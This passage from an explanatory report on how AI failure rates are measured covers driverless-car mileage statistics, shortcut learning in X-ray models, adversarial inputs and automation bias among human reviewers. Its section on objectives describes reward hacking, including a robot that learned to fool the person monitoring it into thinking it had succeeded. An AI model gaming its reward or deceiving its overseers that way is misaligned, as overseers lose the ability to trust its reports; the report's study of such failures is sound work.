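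If failures are clustered, it takes more miles to show that deaths are rare. Suppose that common-cause failures make deaths in a driverless fleet come in groups of five. The rule of three then applies to the groups, so the bound is 3/n for groups and 15/n for deaths. Showing the same death rate would take almost 1.4 billion miles instead of 275 million. A flaw that only a very rare condition triggers might not show up in the count at all.

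### Substitutes for exposure

Testing takes fewer miles if we count events more common than deaths. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, it would take 1.6 million crash-free miles to show that a fleet matches the human rate of reported crashes, and 3.9 million injury-free miles to show the same for reported injuries. Showing a 20 percent improvement would take 65 million miles for crashes and 161 million for injuries.

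Using minor crashes as a proxy for deaths assumes that human drivers and driverless cars have the same ratio of minor crashes to deaths. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. If a driverless fleet had half as many crashes per mile but one death for every 60 crashes, its death rate would be 45 percent above the human one. This could happen if the software were excellent at avoiding minor collisions but occasionally failed to brake at all. Waymo partly avoids the problem by counting crashes that cause serious injury or death as one category, although a combined count won't reveal a rise in the share that are fatal.

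The human baseline is also least reliable for minor crashes, because people often don't report them. Kalra and Paddock cite one estimate in which counting unreported crashes would double the human crash rate, from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles, but counting unreported injuries would raise the injury rate by only a third.

Near misses are even more common. When a safety driver takes over from a test car, developers can analyse whether the car would have crashed without her. Their answer depends on a model of what the car and everyone around it would have done next, so evidence from near misses has the same weaknesses as simulation.

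Simulation can supply billions of miles cheaply. Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have made very long test runs feasible, but point out that we may then doubt the simulator and the program that checks the software's outputs. Bishop objects that a test built from the same specification as the software will leave out the same features of the real world.

Waymo has used simulation to study deaths directly, by reconstructing human drivers' fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replacing a driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but people caused all the crashes in the sample, so it doesn't include any that only a machine would cause, such as by braking hard for a face on an advertisement.

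Bayesian methods reduce the mileage needed by using what engineers knew before testing. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. If the prior is a simple exponential distribution with a mean of 1/b, it works like b extra miles of failure-free driving, and the bound after n real failure-free miles is 3/(b + n). A prior equivalent to 175 million miles would leave a fleet only 100 million to drive. The result is also easier to interpret, because it directly gives a 95 percent probability that the failure rate is below the bound.

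*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* defends informative priors because supposedly neutral ones can lead to conflicting recommendations. It also warns that using the 95 percent bound to be cautious may backfire in later decisions. For example, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that nobody saw in the trials, which can make them look more common than they are.

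The prior is hard to justify. It supplies nearly two thirds of the evidence in the driving example, so a regulator who doubts the company's judgement has little reason to accept the conclusion. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the point that experts can rarely be certain of a safety claim. Even a small doubt can greatly raise the estimated chance of failure. Suppose an expert is 99.9 percent sure that a reactor's protection system fails on fewer than one demand in a billion. If nothing is known about how the system behaves when the expert is wrong, the most cautious assumption is that it then fails every time, which makes its overall chance of failure on each demand about 1 in 1,000.

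A safety case combines all these kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo prepares one before it releases a new configuration, describing the system, how it was tested and the results. The argument depends on a complete list of hazards, and Bishop notes that no method guarantees one. Safety cases also rely on good engineering practice, whose effect on failure rates is poorly known. Littlewood and Strigini find it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 can't agree on what following its recommended practices shows about a finished system. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard strongly recommends statistical testing at its highest level, but states elsewhere that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

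Kalra and Paddock expect uncertainty to remain after all of this, and they recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as results come in. Much of the driving that produces those results would then take place on public roads, among pedestrians who had not agreed to be part of a study.

### Hospital software, assistants and weapons

Of these systems, driverless cars have the failure rate that is easiest to measure. Their computers record every mile, a serious crash is hard to overlook, and a US federal order requires operators to report crashes. A hospital can count the scans its software has read, but the errors are harder to count. To show that the software contributes to a death in fewer than 1 in 100,000 scans, researchers would need 300,000 scans with no such death, and would have to follow the patients for long enough to be sure. They might then have to repeat the test for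 another make of scanner, because models trained on particular MRI machines lose accuracy on others, according to the National Academies.

Assistants are used more than enough to show that a failure is rare. A service that gives a billion answers a day produces 30 million in about 43 minutes. If none of those answers led to an injury, that would be enough to show an injury rate below one in ten million. But the company sees only the conversation, and a user who takes the wrong dose of a medicine because of an answer may never tell anyone.

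For targeting software, the exposure would be the number of people and objects it has classified, which armed forces seldom publish. They may never find out whether a man killed in a strike was a fighter, and a target the software missed may leave no trace. To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000, investigators would have to check 3,000 identifications on the ground, in conditions like those of the war where the software will be used, and find every one correct.

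## Laboratory tests of models: where the errors come from

Counting a model's failures in use is slow and doesn't explain why they happen. In a laboratory, researchers can choose inputs they expect to cause trouble and run a model on thousands of them in a day. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the amount of blur in a photograph, and see whether the model's answer changes. But the resulting error rate applies only to the inputs they chose.

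### Inputs unlike the training data

When an image resembles a network's training examples, the network's earlier layers produce patterns that the last layer can classify correctly. Under distribution shift, when images differ from the training examples, those patterns change. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that many vision models rely on texture, and blur removes the fine detail in textures. It also cites a finding that in CLIP, a widely used family of image models, the internal representations of images become more alike as damage to the images gets worse, so there is less difference between the representations of a bicycle and a pushchair.

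*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a standard test of how well models recognize objects in damaged pictures. It takes photographs from ImageNet, a large collection in which a model has to name the object in each picture, and adds 15 kinds of damage, including noise, snow, fog and several kinds of blur, each at five strengths. A model's score is its number of errors relative to AlexNet, an older network, on the same damaged pictures. ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, made only 55 percent as many errors as AlexNet on clean pictures but about 77 percent as many on damaged ones, so its improvement only partly carried over.

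Recent models do much better. The image model in Meta's *DINOv3* (2025) correctly names 88.4 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 79 percent of those in ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs. Its predecessor scored 66.4 percent on ObjectNet. An object detector built on DINOv3 scored slightly higher on pictures with six kinds of distribution shift than on ordinary ones.

Models that answer questions about pictures can lose more accuracy from a change that looks mild to people than from one that looks severe. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models with downloadable weights on 133 combinations of alteration and strength. Making a picture much darker lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, whereas a mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Resampling or warping a picture lowered accuracy by up to 34 points, and turning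 it upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 alterations at full strength. Most mild alterations did almost no harm. An engineer who tests a camera in the conditions that look worst to people may therefore miss the alterations that are worst for the model, which could include routine resizing.

Such weaknesses can spread because many products build on the same few general-purpose image models. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these models, from OpenAI and Meta, on nine kinds of everyday editing, such as compression and changes of contrast. The models were generally not robust, and the edits also reduced the accuracy of applications that used their outputs. None of these tests covers the proprietary software inside robotaxis, so they are better evidence of which changes can disrupt learned vision systems than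 of how well any particular car's system performs.

### Accidental cues

A network's loss is the same whether it predicts the correct label from a patient's lungs or from something printed in the corner of the X-ray.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2 percent of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained a network on X-rays from both and measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from the third system, in Indiana.

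Much of the higher score came from telling the two hospitals apart. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave a score of 0.861. When the researchers tested the network on one hospital at a time, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Another network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of the two hospitals' X-rays. Zech and colleagues also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Training on a tenfold difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals raised the score on X-rays from those two hospitals, but not on those from Indiana.

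Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained detectors on data in which all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another, so a detector could get every answer right by recognising the source. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021) reproduced this set-up with 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH and 408 positive ones, mostly from the figures of scientific papers. The trained networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

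To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues mapped which parts of each X-ray most influenced the output. The maps often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. When the team swapped these letters between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million in the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 in the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The networks could also detect real signs of disease in the lungs, but these accounted for only a minority of their performance.

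Testing a model at a second hospital doesn't always expose a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there too. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network can score well at each by detecting the patient's sex. Performance can also drop within a single hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second group of patients at the same institution.

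Improving the quality of training data helps more than adding to its quantity. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models trained to look for specific shortcuts. These models found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that shortcuts are not limited to COVID-19 or to one type of network, and that adding data does not necessarily remove them.

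### Equal scores, different behaviour

Many different settings of the weights can give the same score on a test set. Chance partly determines which one a developer gets, because training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order. If the settings behave differently on other inputs, the developer can't tell from the test score which one she has. Researchers call this underspecification.

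Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed in 2020 that models with nearly equal scores on ordinary tests can perform differently on unfamiliar data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the same data and program, changing only the random starting point. The copies scored almost identically on ordinary test pictures but varied much more on some of the damaged pictures in ImageNet-C. The team found the same pattern in models that grade eye disease from photographs of the retina, which were equally good on images from familiar cameras but differed on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

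Current models with similar test scores also differ, although they have different designs and training data as well as different starting points. These figures come from *DINOv3*:

| Model | Ordinary ImageNet pictures (% correct) | ObjectNet (% correct) | ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0 | 68.4 | 27.1 |
| AIMv2 | 87.9 | 69.0 | 29.5 |
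| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 71.9 | 33.0 |

A buyer who looked only at the ordinary score would see a difference of half a point between the best and the worst. The order also depends on the test, since EVA-CLIP is the worst of the four on damaged pictures but the second best on ObjectNet. A regulator that has approved one version of a model therefore knows less about the next version than one might assume, even if the maker changed only the random starting point.

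### Confidence in wrong answers

Most classifiers give a confidence score with each answer. A model is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. Calibration matters most when software passes doubtful cases to a person. A hospital can have radiologists read every low-confidence scan, but that won't catch the errors the model makes with high confidence.

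Overconfidence comes partly from how classifiers are built and trained. The last step usually converts the network's scores into percentages that add up to 100 across the categories it was trained on. A model trained only on cats and dogs must therefore divide 100 percent between them even when the picture shows a toaster. Training also keeps pushing the model's confidence in correct labels towards 100 percent long after it labels the training examples correctly, because doing so still lowers the loss.

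Chatbots can state their confidence in words, and researchers have compared this stated confidence with the chatbots' accuracy on 2,500 very hard academic questions. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives results that Scale AI published in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 46 percent of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 51 percent, which is roughly the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy. GPT-5.4 Pro answered 44 percent correctly but had a lower calibration error, 38 percent. Amazon's much weaker Nova Pro had a calibration error of 80 percent.

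These figures probably exaggerate the problem in everyday use. The exam's creators kept questions that leading models of the time had failed, which removed many cases where a model was confident and right. All three models also have successors.

### Deliberate changes to the input

Fog affects an image in the same way whichever model will process it. An attacker can calculate which changes to the image will most reduce a particular model's performance, using the same mathematics that adjusts the model's weights in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish between a model's average performance under common kinds of image damage and its performance under the worst possible small change.

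Suppose a model multiplies each of an image's 150,000 colour values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If every value changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.04. If an attacker instead matches the direction of each change to the sign of its weight, the changes all raise the total, by 15 altogether. The altered image looks no different to a person in either case, but the attacker's changes have nearly 400 times the effect. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes add up in them in the same way.

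Attackers can also use physical objects. Arnold and Toner mention a well-known study in which a few small stickers made vision systems overlook stop signs. In one such experiment, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier mistook it for a speed-limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 85 percent of the video frames they sampled from a moving car. The experiment tested only the classifier, and a car that also had a map of the junctions might still have stopped.

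An enemy has a much stronger motive to deceive targeting software than a vandal has to put stickers on road signs. In one of Arnold and Toner's invented scenarios, insurgents steal an air force's recognition software and use it to design two patterns. One makes the software classify a vehicle as harmless, and the other makes it classify a vehicle as an enemy. The insurgents paint the first on their own convoy and the second on school buses, and analysts then order strikes on the buses.

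Hendrycks and Dietterich report that new attacks often quickly defeat defences against earlier ones. They found that one defeated defence made a model more stable under ordinary small changes to images, so a defence that fails against attackers may still be worth keeping.

### Objectives that leave something out

Specification failures can occur on ordinary inputs, without an attacker, because the number that training raises or lowers measures only part of what people want. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving the intended purpose.

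Laboratories have produced many examples. Arnold and Toner mention a boat in a video game that learned to set itself on fire to earn points. The game gave points for hitting targets along a racecourse, and the boat learned to circle through the same few targets, colliding repeatedly and never finishing the race. They also mention a robot that learned to trick the person monitoring it into thinking it was succeeding at its task. The robot's score depended on what that person could see, so training rewarded it for appearing to succeed.

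These failures were easy to spot. Anyone watching could see, for example, that the burning boat wasn't winning the race. An omission from the objective is harder to notice when the harm appears later or affects something nobody measures. In another invented scenario, a power company's software earns large profits during a heatwave by constantly changing the output of the company's turbines. The software's objective doesn't include wear, and dozens of turbines break down after five weeks.

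### Best performance and consistency

Most tests give a model one attempt at each question, or several attempts and credit for the best. A safety engineer also needs to know how reliably it gets the same easy task right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measured this for 18 current models. The researchers wrote 544 simple questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a rearranged picture. Typical tasks are counting the mugs without steam or giving the colours of letters in a neon sign. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers the researchers calculated the chance that it would get all four questions in a family right four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

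| Model | Single answers correct | Families with all 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop occurs because even a small error rate adds up over 16 attempts. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would get all 16 right in only 70 percent of families. It does better because its errors are concentrated in about a dozen questions that it gets wrong nearly every time, so asking it those questions again would rarely help. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

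Different companies' models also tend to fail on the same questions. In one family of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. There were 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that question, and 11 wrong answers in total on the other three. A second model from another company may therefore be a poor backup.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent) and miscounting objects (23 percent). Another AI model assigned these causes, but a second one gave a similar share for visual errors, 72 percent. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. When the researchers cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency fell by 42 points on mathematical tasks but only 3 on visual ones. Extra reasoning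 can catch an arithmetic mistake, but it helps little if the model has misread the picture.

In 8 percent of wrong answers, a model gave the textbook solution to a well-known puzzle whose details had changed, or accepted a false premise. As with the chest X-ray networks that used side markers, a familiar cue replaced the evidence that mattered. Anthropic's models expressed doubt in 39 percent of failed cases, compared with 14 percent for Google's and 7 percent for OpenAI's. A user can't tell how useful these warnings are without knowing how often the models also hedge when they are right.

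Individual people answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three out of four people solved. The results therefore don't show that people are better at these tasks overall, and nobody measured how consistent people are over repeated attempts. But among the candidate questions, people were most accurate on the visual ones, where the models were weakest. A person supervising such a model may therefore wrongly expect it to be reliable on tasks that people find easy.

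### How often the failing inputs occur

Test scores depend heavily on how researchers choose the questions. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also tested models on visual questions that people find easy. GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6 percent of them within three tries, but only 27.5 percent of the counting questions. It answered 96.8 percent of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on a single try. Both teams chose questions partly because models failed them, and Su and colleagues removed the ones that models could already solve reliably. Neither benchmark measures how often the model would misread a picture from an ordinary user.

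To estimate a model's error rate in use, testers have to weight its error rate in each condition by how common that condition is. Suppose a detector misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians in ordinary weather and 1 in 10 in freezing fog. If 1 in 1,000 pedestrians is in freezing fog, the overall rate is about 2 in 10,000. If 1 in 100 is, the rate rises to about 11 in 10,000, although the detector is the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich include the real frequency of each kind of image corruption in their definition of robustness, but their benchmark gives all 15 kinds equal weight, so a model's score doesn't reflect how often it snows where the model will be used.

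These frequencies follow a different pattern in each field. Cars meet a long list of strange scenes, each so rare that a test fleet may never record it, and the total risk depends on how many such scenes there are. When a hospital buys a new scanner, every image changes, so a model that had worked for years could start to fail for all its patients on the same day. In war, how often a failing input appears depends on whether the enemy has discovered it. A pattern that fools a targeting system may never appear during testing and then appear on every vehicle in a convoy. Users of an assistant can type anything, including requests its developers never thought of, so testers have no fixed population of questions from which to draw a fair sample.

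Laboratory tests also usually examine the model alone. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no search engine or other tools, and ImageNet-C consists of single photographs, so neither test measures how often a later image, a second sensor or a person would catch an error.

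## Experiments on people who supervise or rely on the machine

Most deployed systems rely on a person to catch their errors. A radiologist reads the scan that software has marked, and a driver watches the road while the car steers. In the formula for expected harm, this person lowers u, the chance that nobody corrects an error in time. Experimenters can measure the reduction by planting errors and counting how many people notice them.

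### How far a reviewer lowers the error rate

Suppose that software gets 10 cases in 1,000 wrong and a reviewer checks all 1,000. If she is alert and catches 80 percent of the errors, 2 remain. If she has come to trust the software and catches only 20 percent, 8 remain. The joint error rate has risen fourfold, from 0.2 to 0.8 percent, although the software has not changed. Small lapses cause the largest proportional increase in errors when the reviewer is excellent, because a fall from catching 99 percent to catching 95 percent multiplies the remaining errors by five.

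More reliable software can make people worse at catching its errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people accept more wrong advice from consistently accurate automation than from automation whose accuracy varies. Suppose an upgrade cuts the software's errors from 40 to 10 per 1,000, but the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80 to 20 percent as her trust grows. Eight errors per 1,000 would get past her both before and after the upgrade.

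Reviewers also spoil some correct outputs, so the full formula has two parts:

joint error rate = p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × d

Here p is the software's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and d is the share of its correct outputs that she replaces with wrong ones. If the alert reviewer wrongly overrules 1 in 100 of the 990 correct outputs, she adds about 10 errors to the 2 she missed, for a total of about 12, compared with 10 for the software alone. Her review reduces the number of errors only if she spoils fewer than about 1 in 124 correct outputs.

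### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias lowers c. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8 percent of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8 percent and very experienced ones 45.5 percent. These figures compare ratings made with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how well the same radiologists would have rated those 12 mammograms with no suggestion.

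In a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings, false alarms misled inexperienced readers but had no net effect on very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes how nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated the scans that triggered false alarms unremarkable in 63.3 percent of readings without AI and 23.3 percent with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63.3 percent both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

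Software can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of the medical evidence, describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the AI's prompts. The table includes these results in the joint calculation.

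| Reviewers | Software errors caught | Left out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Breast-screening readers working unaided | 71% | 2.9 |
| Very experienced radiologists shown a wrong rating | 45.5% | 5.5 |
| Breast-screening readers relying on prompts | 39% | 6.1 |
| Moderately experienced radiologists shown a wrong rating | 24.8% | 7.5 |
| Inexperienced radiologists shown a wrong rating | 19.8% | 8.0 |

The rows count different things, since a rating one step too high is less serious than a missed cancer.

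Doctors respond similarly to faulty written advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 14 points lower than the other half on a 100-point scale of diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment. If the errors did no harm in the three cases without them, the loss in the faulty cases averaged 28 points. About 70 percent of each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

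People may not defer to machines more than they defer to other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants then saw advice said to come from an algorithm or a human analyst, and they changed their answer 23 percent of the time. With advice from the algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for people in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Switching was often sensible, because some of the advice was right and participants had averaged only 53 percent correct in the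 practice rounds, barely better than guessing.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They looked at the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide. After adjustment for practice scores and other differences, the cadets had an 8.3 percent chance of switching to a wrong answer when the algorithm gave bad advice, compared with 18.2 percent for members of the public of similar age and education. Training may explain the gap, but the cadets were volunteers from one academy, and the public sample had taken the test three years earlier.

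Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. But the number of trials analyzed is about the same as the number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the 45 percent probably includes many trials in which a person's first answer was already right and they had nothing to change.

### Attention and time

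A person can fail as a supervisor without believing anything false about the machine. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. No machine was giving them advice, so trust in a machine can't explain the decline.

Partly automated cars create the same kind of task, because the car steers and controls its speed while the driver stays ready to intervene. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that monotonous supervision can cause attention fatigue and that many drivers also trust the technology too much. In an earlier field trial, researchers from the institute and MIT followed 20 drivers for a month. Those with lane-centring were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement,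 such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, at the end of the month as at the beginning. The group was small, but it is worrying that the drivers became less attentive with practice. Professional supervisors can lapse too, as the safety driver did before a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

An inattentive driver also needs time to work out what is happening. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control at 70 miles an hour. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which a car would travel about 60 to 800 metres. Even the fastest response would be too slow for a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h. Nothing was wrong on the simulated road, so the drivers had no reason to hurry. In an analysis of 129 takeover studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that drivers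 respond faster in urgent situations and when they have already taken over once in the same experiment. The second finding suggests that repeated tests underestimate how long a surprised driver would take.

Reviewers at a desk can also run out of time. Suppose a proper check takes three minutes and a reviewer receives 200 cases in an eight-hour day. She can check only 160, so even without mistakes her catch rate can't exceed 80 percent. If the software lets her employer double her caseload, the maximum falls to 40 percent. She needs fewer cases or a quicker way to check them, so a warning about automation bias would not help. The same limit applies to an officer who has only seconds to review each suggested target. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both allowed less time and hid more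 of the aircraft, so time pressure was only one possible cause.

### Loss of skill

Supervisors who seldom do the task themselves may get worse at it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without the software, either in the three months before its introduction or in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on AI (Rogelberg 2025). Sánchez notes that differences in patients or season might also explain the fall, since the procedures were not randomly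 assigned to the two periods.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7 percent of procedures before they used the software and 30.0 percent after they stopped. These results make a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, but they are consistent with a fall of about 4 percentage points. Unlike the Polish study, the trial left out smaller polyps, and three of the doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Loss of skill therefore remains a plausible risk, but its size is unknown.

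### When review works

Software usually helps people on average, even when it sometimes misleads them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors 16 questions each about skin conditions. The doctors answered alone, then saw a language model's answer, with citations, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

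By the paper's counts, the software was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors reached the right answer in 31 of those. But they were wrong in another 67 where the software was right, mostly because they stuck to their first answer. The doctors and software together therefore made 128 errors, 36 more than the software would have made alone. In the formula, c was 34 percent and d was 10 percent.

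Citations made the doctors more willing to accept both good and bad advice. When the software was wrong, doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the software's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. Other explanations have had limited success too. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not stop biased recommendations from lowering doctors' accuracy.

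Other trials have found that a doctor working with software can do worse than the software alone. Sánchez describes one in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with it and 74 percent without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. *AI Consilium* reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI whether it gave the first or the second opinion, but the pair was not clearly better than the AI alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) found that across 106 experiments, people and machines together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but tended to do better than either alone when the person was better at the task than the machine. Such a person is probably also better at judging when to overrule it.

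A person and a machine together can also do better than either alone if each finds what the other misses. Suppose an endoscopist misses 30 polyps in 100 and the software misses 20. If their misses are independent, only 6 are missed by both. But if the endoscopist stops searching wherever the software shows nothing, together they miss at least 20.

In practice, endoscopists seem to keep much of this advantage. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports an analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients, in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20 percent and cut the share of adenomas missed by 55 percent. Doctors using AI also removed 39 percent more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. In a large Swedish mammography trial, screening with AI support also found more cancers.

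Sánchez suggests that doctors and software work well together on these tasks because the software points to a spot that the doctor can quickly inspect. A written diagnosis is harder to check, because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making it. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits most of the results.

Doctors may also review advice better if they know which answers are more likely to be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal of how far to trust its advice on each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The method may work less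 well on errors that ChatGPT makes on its own, because different companies' models often fail on the same questions and might all rate a wrong answer highly.

### From planted errors to routine use

Experimenters plant errors because natural ones are usually too rare to study. Dratsch and colleagues put 12 wrong suggestions into a set of 40 mammograms. If the software were wrong once in 1,000 mammograms, a radiologist would have to read about 12,000 to see that many. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can sway even very experienced radiologists, but how often they catch the errors may be different in a clinic. Doctors have more reason to be careful with real patients, though months of correct suggestions may make them less careful.

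When software is rarely wrong, even a serious bias toward accepting its output causes few errors in total. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations, and 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

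Benefits measured in trials may shrink in routine use. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 colonoscopies. Doctors found adenomas in 29.5 percent of procedures with AI and 27.3 percent without, a relative gain of 8 percent. The relative gain in the randomised trials was 20 percent. Detection of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not differ significantly.

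Sánchez proposes that hospitals monitor how often doctors overrule the software and test how well they work without it. The overrule rate alone doesn't show whether the doctors were right to overrule it, so a hospital would also need cases with known answers. Airports already do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and record whether the screeners notice.

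## Tests of assistants: mishearing, wrong answers and invented text

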